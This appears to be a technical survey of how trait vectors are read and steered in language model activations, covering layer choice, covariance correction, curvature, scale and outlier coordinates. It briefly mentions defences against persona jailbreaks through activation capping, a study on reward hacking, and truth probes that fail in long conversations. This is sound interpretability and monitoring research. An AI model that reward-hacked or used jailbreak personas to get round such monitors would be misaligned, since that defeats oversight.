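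These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The steering columns show how far the mean difference shifted the model towards true answers or positive words. These two columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Layer | Truth, reading | Truth, steering | Sentiment, reading | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
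| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The choice of layer hardly affected how well properties could be read. For any model and property, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across the layers from three-eighths of the depth upwards. Even at layer 4, well inside the region where the Jacobian lens gave noise in Claude, AUROC was around 0.9.

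The effect of steering on truthfulness peaked at layer 10 and had almost vanished by layer 28, while its effect on sentiment kept growing. Choosing the layer where steering had the most effect would have meant using layer 10 for truthfulness and layer 28 for sentiment, although both were easiest to read at layer 14.

The sentiment result may be partly due to the researchers' measure, which was whether the next word was more likely to be one like "great" than one like "terrible". Late layers prepare the next token, so steering there could raise the probability of "great" directly without making the model more positive about anything.

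Trait readings could depend more on the layer than the flat results in this table suggest. At each layer, Sadeghi and Becker reported the best of six directions, most of them adjusted for how activations vary within each group. Trait vectors are plain mean differences, without that adjustment. In the main experiments, the plain mean difference performed much worse than the best direction, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 at the chosen layer, compared with 0.96 to 0.98.

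### Testing the chosen layer on new data

Testing many layers and keeping the best tends to overstate how good that layer is. Suppose all 22 layers in a sweep have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each one on 50 examples. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would typically be about 91%. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

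To avoid overstating a layer's accuracy, researchers can choose the layer on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another. In their multiple-choice experiments, Hundia and colleagues used 300 examples to build the vector and calculate d′, 50 others to choose the layer and strength, and another 50 to report the result. Sadeghi and Becker initially used the same data to choose the best direction at each layer and to report its performance. When they repeated the analysis with separate data, their layer still came within 0.006 of the best AUROC for every model and property.

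The index d′ has a similar problem, because the researcher calculates it from the same responses that produced the vector. If the activations of 100 trait and 100 control responses were pure noise, equally spread over 3,584 dimensions, the two averages would still differ slightly in every dimension by chance. The vector between them would combine these differences and have a d′ of about √(2 × 3,584/100), or 8.5, even though there was no trait to find. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is much smaller. It also affects all layers, which may be why d′ still ranks them well. But a high d′ is weak evidence that a layer carries a trait unless it is also high on new responses.

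### Capping activations at several layers

Lu and colleagues mapped the Assistant Axis at the middle layer, which is layer 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B. To stop the projection onto the axis from falling below a threshold τ, they used a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold τ is 2. The activation (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, which is above the threshold, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 0, so the minimum is −2. The formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (5.2, −1.4), which has a projection of 2. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

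This operation sets a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), a paper on models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, calls this kind of operation a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit. It applies both only at layer 35, at every token of the model's reasoning.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They calculated a separate axis for each layer and tried ranges of different widths and depths. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both well past the middle. They set the threshold τ to the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of responses, some from the default Assistant and others from a model playing a character.

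With these settings, the model gave harmful responses nearly 60% less often to jailbreaks that assign it a persona. Its scores did not fall on benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the figures may slightly overstate the benefit. But with 1,100 jailbreak prompts, chance could explain only a small part of such a large drop.

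Other interventions can work at a single layer. When Lu and colleagues added a vector along the axis at a middle layer, the models became more likely or less likely to take on other characters. Capping is gentler because it changes an activation only if it crosses the threshold, and then only moves it back to the threshold. Later layers can undo this correction by writing along the axis again, using information from the prompt or from other directions in the stream. Capping those layers too would prevent this, which is probably why capping a range of layers works better.

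Danilov and colleagues found direct evidence that the effect of a change at one layer can vary across later layers. They steered features at layer 9, 17 or 22 of Gemma 3 4B and measured the effect at later layers along an axis that runs from the Assistant to other personas. For at least one group of features, the effect did not grow or fade steadily, and how it varied depended on which layer they steered.

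Restoring the projection may not restore the behaviour either. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how a model's persona drifts during long coding sessions, tested this in Qwen 3 32B. It measured how far the projection onto the Assistant Axis had moved by late in a session, then added a vector at layer 32 to move it back. The projection recovered smoothly as the vector's strength increased, which is nearly guaranteed when the vector lies along the axis, but the judge model's score for the drifted behaviour did not recover. The axis may not control that behaviour, or layer 32 may be the wrong place to change it, since the range that worked for capping in the same model begins 14 layers later.

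## The assumption that a trait is a straight direction

Once researchers have chosen a layer, they measure a trait by projecting the layer's activations onto a single direction. This treats the trait as a straight line through a space of thousands of dimensions and gives every response a position on that line. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations.

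In 2013 researchers found that they could do a kind of arithmetic with the vectors a model learns for single words, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of straight directions from that finding to later work that found directions for properties such as honesty in large models. It also cites a possible explanation for a "truth" direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text, and false ones near false ones, so tracking which kind of text it is processing helps a model predict what comes next.

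For a trait vector, the hypothesis combines four claims:

- A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can detect the trait.
- Adding the trait vector to the stream makes the model show the trait.
- A larger projection means a stronger trait.
- The same direction stands for the trait in every context.

A vector can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another.

### Superposition and interference

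The residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has at most 3,584 mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more features. They can do this with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. High-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of such directions. Superposition works because only a small share of the features is active at any token.

Features whose directions are not orthogonal interfere with each other's readings. Suppose a feature for formal language has a cosine of 0.2 with the sycophancy direction. A response that activates this feature with a strength of 5 adds 1 to the sycophancy reading, even if it contains no flattery.

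Accidental overlaps are usually much smaller than this: random directions in this stream have a cosine of about 0.017. A hundred unrelated features of strength 1 would together shift a reading by about 0.17, because their effects partly cancel.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers describe a clear case of interference in a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which pushes the model toward predicting "utions" after "IN". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection only makes the predictions worse. The researchers attribute it to fitting so many connections into 256 dimensions. A large dot product between two directions therefore doesn't prove that the connection is useful to the model.

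Trait vectors overlap far more than random directions do. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes vectors for eight reasoning personas and measures their effective rank, which would be 8 if the vectors spread evenly over eight directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominated. The values ranged from 1.85 to 3.74. Lu and colleagues also found a lot of shared structure among their 240 traits. In all three of their models, the main direction of variation ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive.

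This isn't superposition in the strict sense, since the traits may really occur together, or the prompts used to extract them may have something in common. But it affects readings in the same way. Suppose the vectors for sycophancy and humour both have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. An activation with 2 units of sycophancy and no humour then gives readings of 2 for sycophancy and 1.2 for humour. If s and h are the true amounts, one can recover them by solving

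s + 0.6h = 2

0.6s + h = 1.2

which gives s = 2 and h = 0. This removes only the overlap between traits on the list. Anything else that overlaps with them, such as formality, still affects the result.

### What the mean difference ignores

The mean difference depends only on two averages, so it doesn't reflect how individual responses vary around them. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the averages of the trait and control responses differ by D = (2, 1). Within each group, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25, so the covariance matrix S is diag(4, 0.25).

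The gap is twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second, but the standard deviation is four times as large (2 against 0.5). The second coordinate is therefore the better guide to the trait, yet the mean difference gives it half the weight of the first. Dividing each gap by its variance corrects this:

S⁻¹D = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

The index d′, used earlier to choose layers, can also compare the two directions. For a direction w it is

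d′ = w·D / √(w·Sw)

| Direction | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | d′ | Correct with a midpoint cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 73% |
| S⁻¹D, (0.5, 4) | 1.24 | 0.55 | 2.24 | 87% |

The gap is smaller along the second direction, but the spread shrinks much more. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no direction separates them better than S⁻¹D. In a real stream the coordinates are correlated, so multiplying by S⁻¹ also uses some of them to cancel noise in others. The last column also assumes normal distributions and groups of equal size.

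The mean difference also includes any other differences between the two groups. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They built vectors for ten concepts from a set of examples in which about 90% came from a single topic. Each vector was the average for one concept minus the average over all concepts. The vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction and scored 46% lower at steering than vectors built from a balanced set.

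The researchers then kept only the part of each vector that lay along directions in which the target concept's examples varied more than those of other concepts. The cosine with the topic fell to 0.07, and the skewed topics now lowered the steering score by only 12%. Such skewed topics are an extreme case, since researchers normally build trait vectors from the same questions on both sides. The correction helped less for the Big Five traits, raising average steering scores from 75–77 out of 100 to 82–86.

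The mean difference can also miss a trait that takes several forms. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean difference is zero whenever two groups have the same average, however much they differ otherwise. Suppose control responses are at (0, 0), and half the jokes are absurd, at (0, 3), while the other half are deadpan, at (0, −3). The jokes average (0, 0), so there is no humour vector. If the jokes are at (2, 3) and (2, −3) instead, the vector is (2, 0). It detects both kinds, but adding it to a control response gives (2, 0), which is halfway between the two kinds of joke and resembles neither.

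### The best directions for reading and for steering

Using S⁻¹D in practice requires estimating the covariance matrix. For 3,584 dimensions it has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and a typical trait vector comes from only 200 responses. With so little data, the matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker dealt with this by adding a constant λ to each diagonal entry:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹D

Here, I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the spread, and as λ grows, w turns towards the mean difference. The researchers tried 13 values of λ as well as the plain mean difference, and tested how well they could read and steer truthfulness and sentiment with each direction. A direction could seem to steer well just by disrupting the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of disruption, measured by how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated sentences.

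Reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading.

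The example above suggests why. If the control average is at (0, 0) and the trait average is at (2, 1), adding the mean difference moves an activation at the control average to the trait average. Adding enough of the probe direction, (0.5, 4), to raise the probe's reading by the same amount moves the activation to (0.15, 1.23) instead. The probe then detects the trait, but the first coordinate has hardly changed. If later layers use the first coordinate to produce the behaviour, this intervention will do very little.

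The results for truthfulness fit this explanation. At the same level of disruption, the best direction for reading changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best direction for reading steered about as well as the mean difference. Some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for reading and steering.

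Using one vector for both steering and detection is therefore a compromise. The mean difference is a sensible choice for steering, but in these experiments it was much worse than the adjusted direction at telling individual examples apart. Steering well doesn't show that a trait vector detects well, and Genadi and colleagues found with their sycophancy probes that a good detector can fail to steer. How much worse the mean difference is at detecting traits is still unclear, because Sadeghi and Becker read single tokens, and averaging over a whole response removes some of the spread that the adjustment corrects for.

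### Agreement between individual differences

Steering along the mean difference often fails too, and it fails more for some behaviours than for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason in 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat. For each question, Braun recorded the activation at the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted the activation at the answer that didn't. The steering vector v is the average of 250 such differences, and their agreement is

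agreement = average of cosine(dᵢ, v)

where dᵢ is the difference for question i. To see what this captures, suppose one behaviour gives the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), while another gives (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both have the same average, (2, 0), and so the same steering vector. But the agreement is 0.89 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second, because its differences mostly point elsewhere and cancel out.

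Higher agreement predicted stronger steering and fewer questions on which steering made the target behaviour less likely. Steering backfired in this way on roughly a third of questions overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A higher d′ along v also predicted success.

Even for the best behaviours, the individual differences agreed only moderately. They were about twice as long as v, compared with more than four times as long for the worst behaviours. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with v would be about 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) for the best behaviours and below 0.25 for the worst.

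Braun concludes that low agreement is a sign that no single direction can represent the behaviour well. But the differences could also disagree because each contains noise from its own question, even if the trait has a single direction. Differences that disagree also partly cancel, which makes v shorter. Braun added each vector at its own length, so behaviours with low agreement were steered less strongly. This could explain why steering had smaller effects on them, but not why it backfired more often.

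Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt was consistently better than the others. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were mostly hard to steer with the rest.

Braun also fitted linear discriminants, which adjust for covariance, and they separated the two groups completely even for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. This is weaker evidence for linear detection than it seems, because Braun tested each discriminant on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled.

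The agreement score would be easy to calculate for trait vectors, since researchers already have a trait response and a control response to each question. They could use the score to spot a problem with a trait before relying on its vector.

### Curved representations and the strength of a trait

To interpret the size of a reading, it helps to put it on a fixed scale. Braun uses one on which the control average is −1 and the trait average is 1:

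κ = 2(h − m)·v / (v·v)

Here h is the activation and m is the midpoint between the two averages. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the new response's projection was 2.5 and the averages were 1 and 3, so κ = 0.5. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar measure for the Big Five, based on projections between a trait's two poles. All such scales assume that a response further along the line shows more of the trait.

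The assumption may fail if the trait follows a curve. Suppose that as a trait gets stronger, the activation moves at a steady pace around a half-circle from (−1, 0) through (0, 1) to (1, 0). The trait direction is the straight line from the first end to the last. The first tenth of the increase in strength moves the reading along that line only 2% of the way, because the curve starts out almost perpendicular to it. The average of the two ends is (0, 0), which isn't on the curve. Yet a linear probe would still predict the strength accurately, with an R² of 0.986 (1 would be perfect).

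Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a real case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe on the stream predicted this number with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve that needed six dimensions. When the researchers replaced the activation's position in these six dimensions with that of another count, the model changed where it broke the line, so it uses these dimensions. They explain the curve as a compromise between a single line, on which 150 values would be hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each value, which would waste space.

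A character count is a much simpler quantity than a trait. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for curvature among about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They estimated that the personas vary along 15 to 23 dimensions. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured distances between personas along these links instead of straight through the space.

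To find out which distance was more meaningful, the researchers used each to predict which of two personas would behave more like a third. Random guessing would be right half the time. Straight-line distance was right in 61% to 62% of cases, and distance along the links in 66% to 68%. Using the links improved accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points for the pairs where the two distances differed most, but by only 1 to 1.5 points where the space was nearly flat.

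Not all of this gain comes from curvature. About two-fifths of it came from adjusting straight-line distance for how much personas vary in each direction, which is the same kind of correction as S⁻¹. Also, 2,000 personas are not many for mapping a surface with around 20 dimensions.

Xu and colleagues also steered the models from one persona to another in ten steps. For the most curved pairs, a step along a straight line moved a Big Five score in the right direction only 47% to 52% of the time, compared with 63% to 69% along the curved path. This is evidence against a steady relationship between position along the line and strength of the trait, though the scores came from a personality questionnaire rather than from behaviour. For the flattest pairs, all methods performed about equally well.

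In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering in two small models. They first divided the control activations for one behaviour, corrigibility, into clusters and calculated the mean difference within each. These local directions were quite different from the overall one. Their curved method maps activations into a space that also includes products of coordinates, takes a straight step there and maps the result back. The size and direction of the step in the original stream depend on where the activation started.

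On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, the curved method did better in seven of eight comparisons. For traits in open-ended responses, the results were mixed. The table shows how much each method raised a judge model's trait score:

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
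| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

The straight vector did better in four cases, the curved method in three, and they tied in one. If these traits are curved in the stream, following the curve doesn't reliably help. For humour, a plain mean difference was better in both models.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

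Researchers usually build a trait vector from single answers to short questions, then use it to monitor much longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a direction keeps its meaning in longer conversations. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, paired each question with each possible answer, and trained a probe to classify the answer as factual or not from the activation at that answer.

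The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give wrong answers. After a few examples, the direction reversed, so that false answers got higher "factuality" readings than true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, so they trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day.

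The new probe still failed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes spiritual claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. The probe's readings stayed about the same for general scientific facts but reversed for questions related to the conversation. The model's accuracy also fell, from 99% to 95% on general facts and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

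When a script had two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even when they were about a conscious language model. The readings also changed little in a 4B version of Gemma. Steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, the direction may have had a stable meaning, something like "what this character would affirm", and been mislabeled as factuality. This would be a problem for someone building a lie detector, but less so for someone measuring character, since the readings did follow the role.

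Trait directions might hold up better or worse than factuality did. Xenos and colleagues tested their corrected vectors in 20-turn conversations, with mildly encouraging results. The vectors kept the target concept near its maximum and the responses stayed fluent, while other steering methods drifted. But steering a model at every turn is quite different from reading traits in a conversation that developed without steering.

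### Why a local straight line may be enough

A short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. If you move 1 unit along a circle of radius 10, you end up 0.05 units from the tangent at your starting point. If you move 5 units, you end up 1.22 units from it, because the gap grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. A trait vector could therefore work well for small differences between similar responses, even if the trait follows a curve over its full range.

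The experiments on curvature support this. Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing from using the curved distance in the flattest regions. Raval and colleagues created artificial data with adjustable curvature and found that straight and curved steering performed about equally well when curvature was low. As curvature increased, straight steering pushed points further from the data, especially at high strengths.

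A local approximation could also explain why Moskvoretskii and colleagues got such different evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, even though all the vectors worked. Each vector might be a reasonable straight-line approximation of a different part of a curved region. Or evil might have several separate directions. The existing results don't distinguish between these explanations.

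If a trait vector is a local approximation, it should work best on responses like those that produced it. A vector from single-turn answers may be fine for comparing other single-turn answers, but applying it to the hundredth message of a role-play extrapolates beyond them. Researchers could test this by repeating the extraction late in a long conversation, with the same questions and opposing instructions, and calculating the cosine similarity between the new vector and the old one.

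## Scale, outlier coordinates and what the numbers mean

A projection of 5 onto a sycophancy vector could be very high in one model and negligible in another, because the residual stream has no natural unit of length. This would be true even if the representation of sycophancy were exactly linear in both models.

### Why a raw projection has no unit

Blocks in a model like Qwen2.5-7B read only a normalised copy of the stream. If we multiplied the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes a block's output to the stream by 10, all the stream vectors would become ten times longer, and every projection would become ten times larger. The normalised copies would stay the same, so the model's predictions would too.

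Activation scale can differ between real models by far more than a factor of ten. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary within a group of similar examples, such as true answers. The average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, which gives typical standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. Along an average direction, a difference of 5 is therefore about 50 standard deviations in Llama and less than a tenth of one in Gemma.

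Stream vectors also tend to get longer with depth, as mentioned earlier. If a block adds an output u to the stream h, the new squared length is

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2h·u + |u|²

When u is perpendicular to h, the middle term is zero and the stream gets longer. The stream gets shorter only if u points against it strongly enough. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that addition alone therefore tends to lengthen the stream. Over the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the length grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base. A trait reading can therefore rise with depth just because the stream as a whole is getting longer.

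Training changes the scale too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the average length in Olmo 3 7B varied widely over pretraining, especially at early checkpoints.

The zero point is no more meaningful than the unit, so a projection of zero doesn't mean that the response lacks the trait. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the control responses had an average projection of 1 rather than 0.

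### Centring, rescaling and reference distributions

Researchers set the zero point by subtracting an average activation before they project, which is called centring. The result depends on what goes into the average. Xenos and colleagues average each concept's examples, then average those averages, so a concept with 900 examples counts no more than one with 100.

To fix the unit, they can divide by the typical length of the stream at that layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built this into their steering formula, so that they could compare checkpoints with very different scales:

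h ← h + c × μ × v/|v|

Here v is the trait vector, μ is the average length of the stream at the chosen layer, and c is the strength. μ was measured at the last prompt token in the model being steered. If v is (3, 4), μ is 100 and c is 0.5, the formula adds 50 × (0.6, 0.8), or (30, 40). At a checkpoint where μ is 10, it adds (3, 4). Both additions are half the average length of the stream. Dividing a projection by μ puts a reading on the same scale.

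Matching lengths also makes control experiments fairer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same length as the real ones, and with vectors built from shuffled trait and control labels. Neither changed trait scores much, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger.

However, the same fraction of the stream's length doesn't always have the same effect. In Apertus-8B, the Evil vector worked at c = 0.5 on later checkpoints but made the text incoherent on the earliest ones, so the researchers used c = 0.2 for those.

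Sadeghi and Becker scale the added vector by the length of each token's own activation vector instead of an average length, as do Xenos and colleagues. For most tokens the choice probably matters little. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested 40 prompts in each of seven models and reports that lengths at a given layer vary little between prompts. But a few tokens have enormous activations, so this method adds a proportionally large vector to them.

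A third correction is to compare a reading with those from many other responses, expressing it as a percentile or as a number of standard deviations from their mean. Lu and colleagues chose their threshold for activation capping this way, using 912,000 responses. They report that the average Assistant response fell at about the 25th percentile. That is oddly low for an axis that points towards the Assistant, and they don't explain it.

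A percentile is easy to compare across layers and models, but it depends on the reference set. A mildly sarcastic reply might be at the 95th percentile among customer-service chats and at the 30th among comedy scripts. The reference scores should use the same layer and pooling rule as the new response's score.

### The rotation argument

Dividing by length treats all coordinates alike. In theory this should be fine, because no coordinate of the stream should be special.

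Because blocks read from the stream and write to it only through matrices, one could rotate every vector in the stream and build the opposite rotation into the matrices that read it. The model would compute the same function with different coordinates. (RMSNorm's learned weights don't prevent this, since one can merge them into the matrices.) A 45-degree rotation turns (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1), so whether a feature occupies one coordinate or two depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

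If training picked the axes at random, it would spread each feature over all the coordinates. In a stream with 3,584 dimensions, a feature of strength 1 would typically add about 0.017 to each coordinate. But researchers have found a few coordinates with values far above the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying them, in GPT-2 in 2021.

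### The search for a cause

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what breaks the symmetry. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had extreme values at one or more tokens.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should be roughly normal, so a kurtosis well above 3 indicates that the axes are special. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. If 999 coordinates are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and one coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 83.

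The model's kurtosis was far above 3. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. They then tested three explanations:

- **Normalisation.** The model used LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that treats coordinates individually. They replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained.
- **Rounding errors.** Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the finished model, its performance hardly changed.
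- **Rounding errors during training.** They trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. Both performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their streams was about 3.

In one of the two new models, every block used the same rotation, and outlier coordinates reappeared when the activations were rotated for use inside the blocks. In the other, each block had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished even after the activations were rotated. The outliers therefore seem to arise when all the blocks share the same axes.

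The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's update using that weight's own recent gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. The researchers tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, but they didn't train a model without it.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran that test on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They compared Adam with RMSProp, which also adjusts each weight's update separately, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't. They also designed OrthoAdam, which randomly rotates the gradients, applies Adam's adjustments, and rotates the resulting update back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

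| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. But OrthoAdam performed nearly as well as Adam on the same schedule without producing outliers. This is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes causes the outliers and that a model doesn't need them to perform well.

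Adam is only part of the explanation. All five models also used a modified softmax in attention and a normalisation with a single learned weight, and removing the outliers took all three changes. When Kaul and colleagues trained with OrthoAdam but restored the standard softmax, the kurtosis was 323. When they kept the modified softmax but used a standard RMSNorm, it was 381.

Newer models may differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers pretrained it with another optimiser, Muon, which might produce fewer outliers because it adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Muon and Adam, and Muon gave lower kurtosis on four of eight benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on two. This is weak evidence about pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from an already pretrained model.

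### What the large coordinates do

Outlier coordinates can still have a function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They found 4 to 38 coordinates per model that were extreme on at least half of the passages.

Setting the outlier coordinates to zero cut next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia 12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14B Qwen model. Removing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers kept only Pythia's 36 outlier coordinates, its most common prediction by far was "the". The outliers raise the scores of frequent words, and the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. Three of the eight models didn't follow this pattern. In Gemma 9B, for example,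 removing the outliers barely affected accuracy.

A trait vector from the last layer could therefore partly reflect how common the words in a response are. If one character speaks plainly and another uses rare words, the outlier coordinates may differ between them for that reason alone. Most of these coordinates aren't outliers in earlier layers, so a reading from the middle of the model should be less affected.

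A different problem in middle layers is massive activations, which are even larger values that occur in a few coordinates and only at a few tokens, mainly the first token of the text and some punctuation marks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early blocks add these values, later blocks leave them almost unchanged, and blocks near the end cancel them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 add them and blocks in layers 27 and 28 remove them, so they are present at layer 20, where researchers often read traits in this model.

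### How one coordinate can hide the others

Two responses with average activations of (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) look almost identical by cosine similarity. Their dot product is 400 and each has a squared length of 401, so their cosine is 400/401, or about 0.998. If the first coordinate is 20 in every response, it doesn't help distinguish them, and subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

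Centring removes the 20, but the average should come from a larger set of responses, because any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 when centred on their own average. The average of these two is (20, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5).

A large coordinate also distorts a cosine with a trait vector. If the trait direction is (0, 1, 0), a response at (20, 1, 0) has a projection of 1 and a cosine of 0.05. If the first coordinate rises to 40, the projection stays at 1 but the cosine halves, although the trait hasn't changed. Dividing by length can therefore make a reading worse when one coordinate accounts for most of the length.

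### When subtracting the averages is enough

A coordinate that averages 20 in both groups becomes zero in the trait vector, as the shared coordinate did in the earlier three-dimensional example. This is an advantage of taking the mean difference over comparing raw activations.

Subtracting the control average from the trait average doesn't fully cancel the large values when they are more common in one group. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of every text and 0 elsewhere, and researchers average over whole texts. If the trait texts have 100 tokens and the control texts have 200, this coordinate averages 10 in the trait texts and 5 in the controls. Suppose a second coordinate measures the trait and is 1 in trait texts and 0 in controls. The trait vector is then (10, 1) − (5, 0) = (5, 1), which points 79 degrees away from the trait's true direction, (0, 1).

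| Text | Average activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average trait text, 100 tokens | (10, 1) | 10.0 |
| Average control text, 200 tokens | (5, 0) | 4.9 |
| New text without the trait, 50 tokens | (20, 0) | 19.6 |
| New text with the trait, 200 tokens | (5, 1) | 5.1 |

The midpoint between the groups is about 7.5, so the vector misclassifies both new texts. It mostly measures length.

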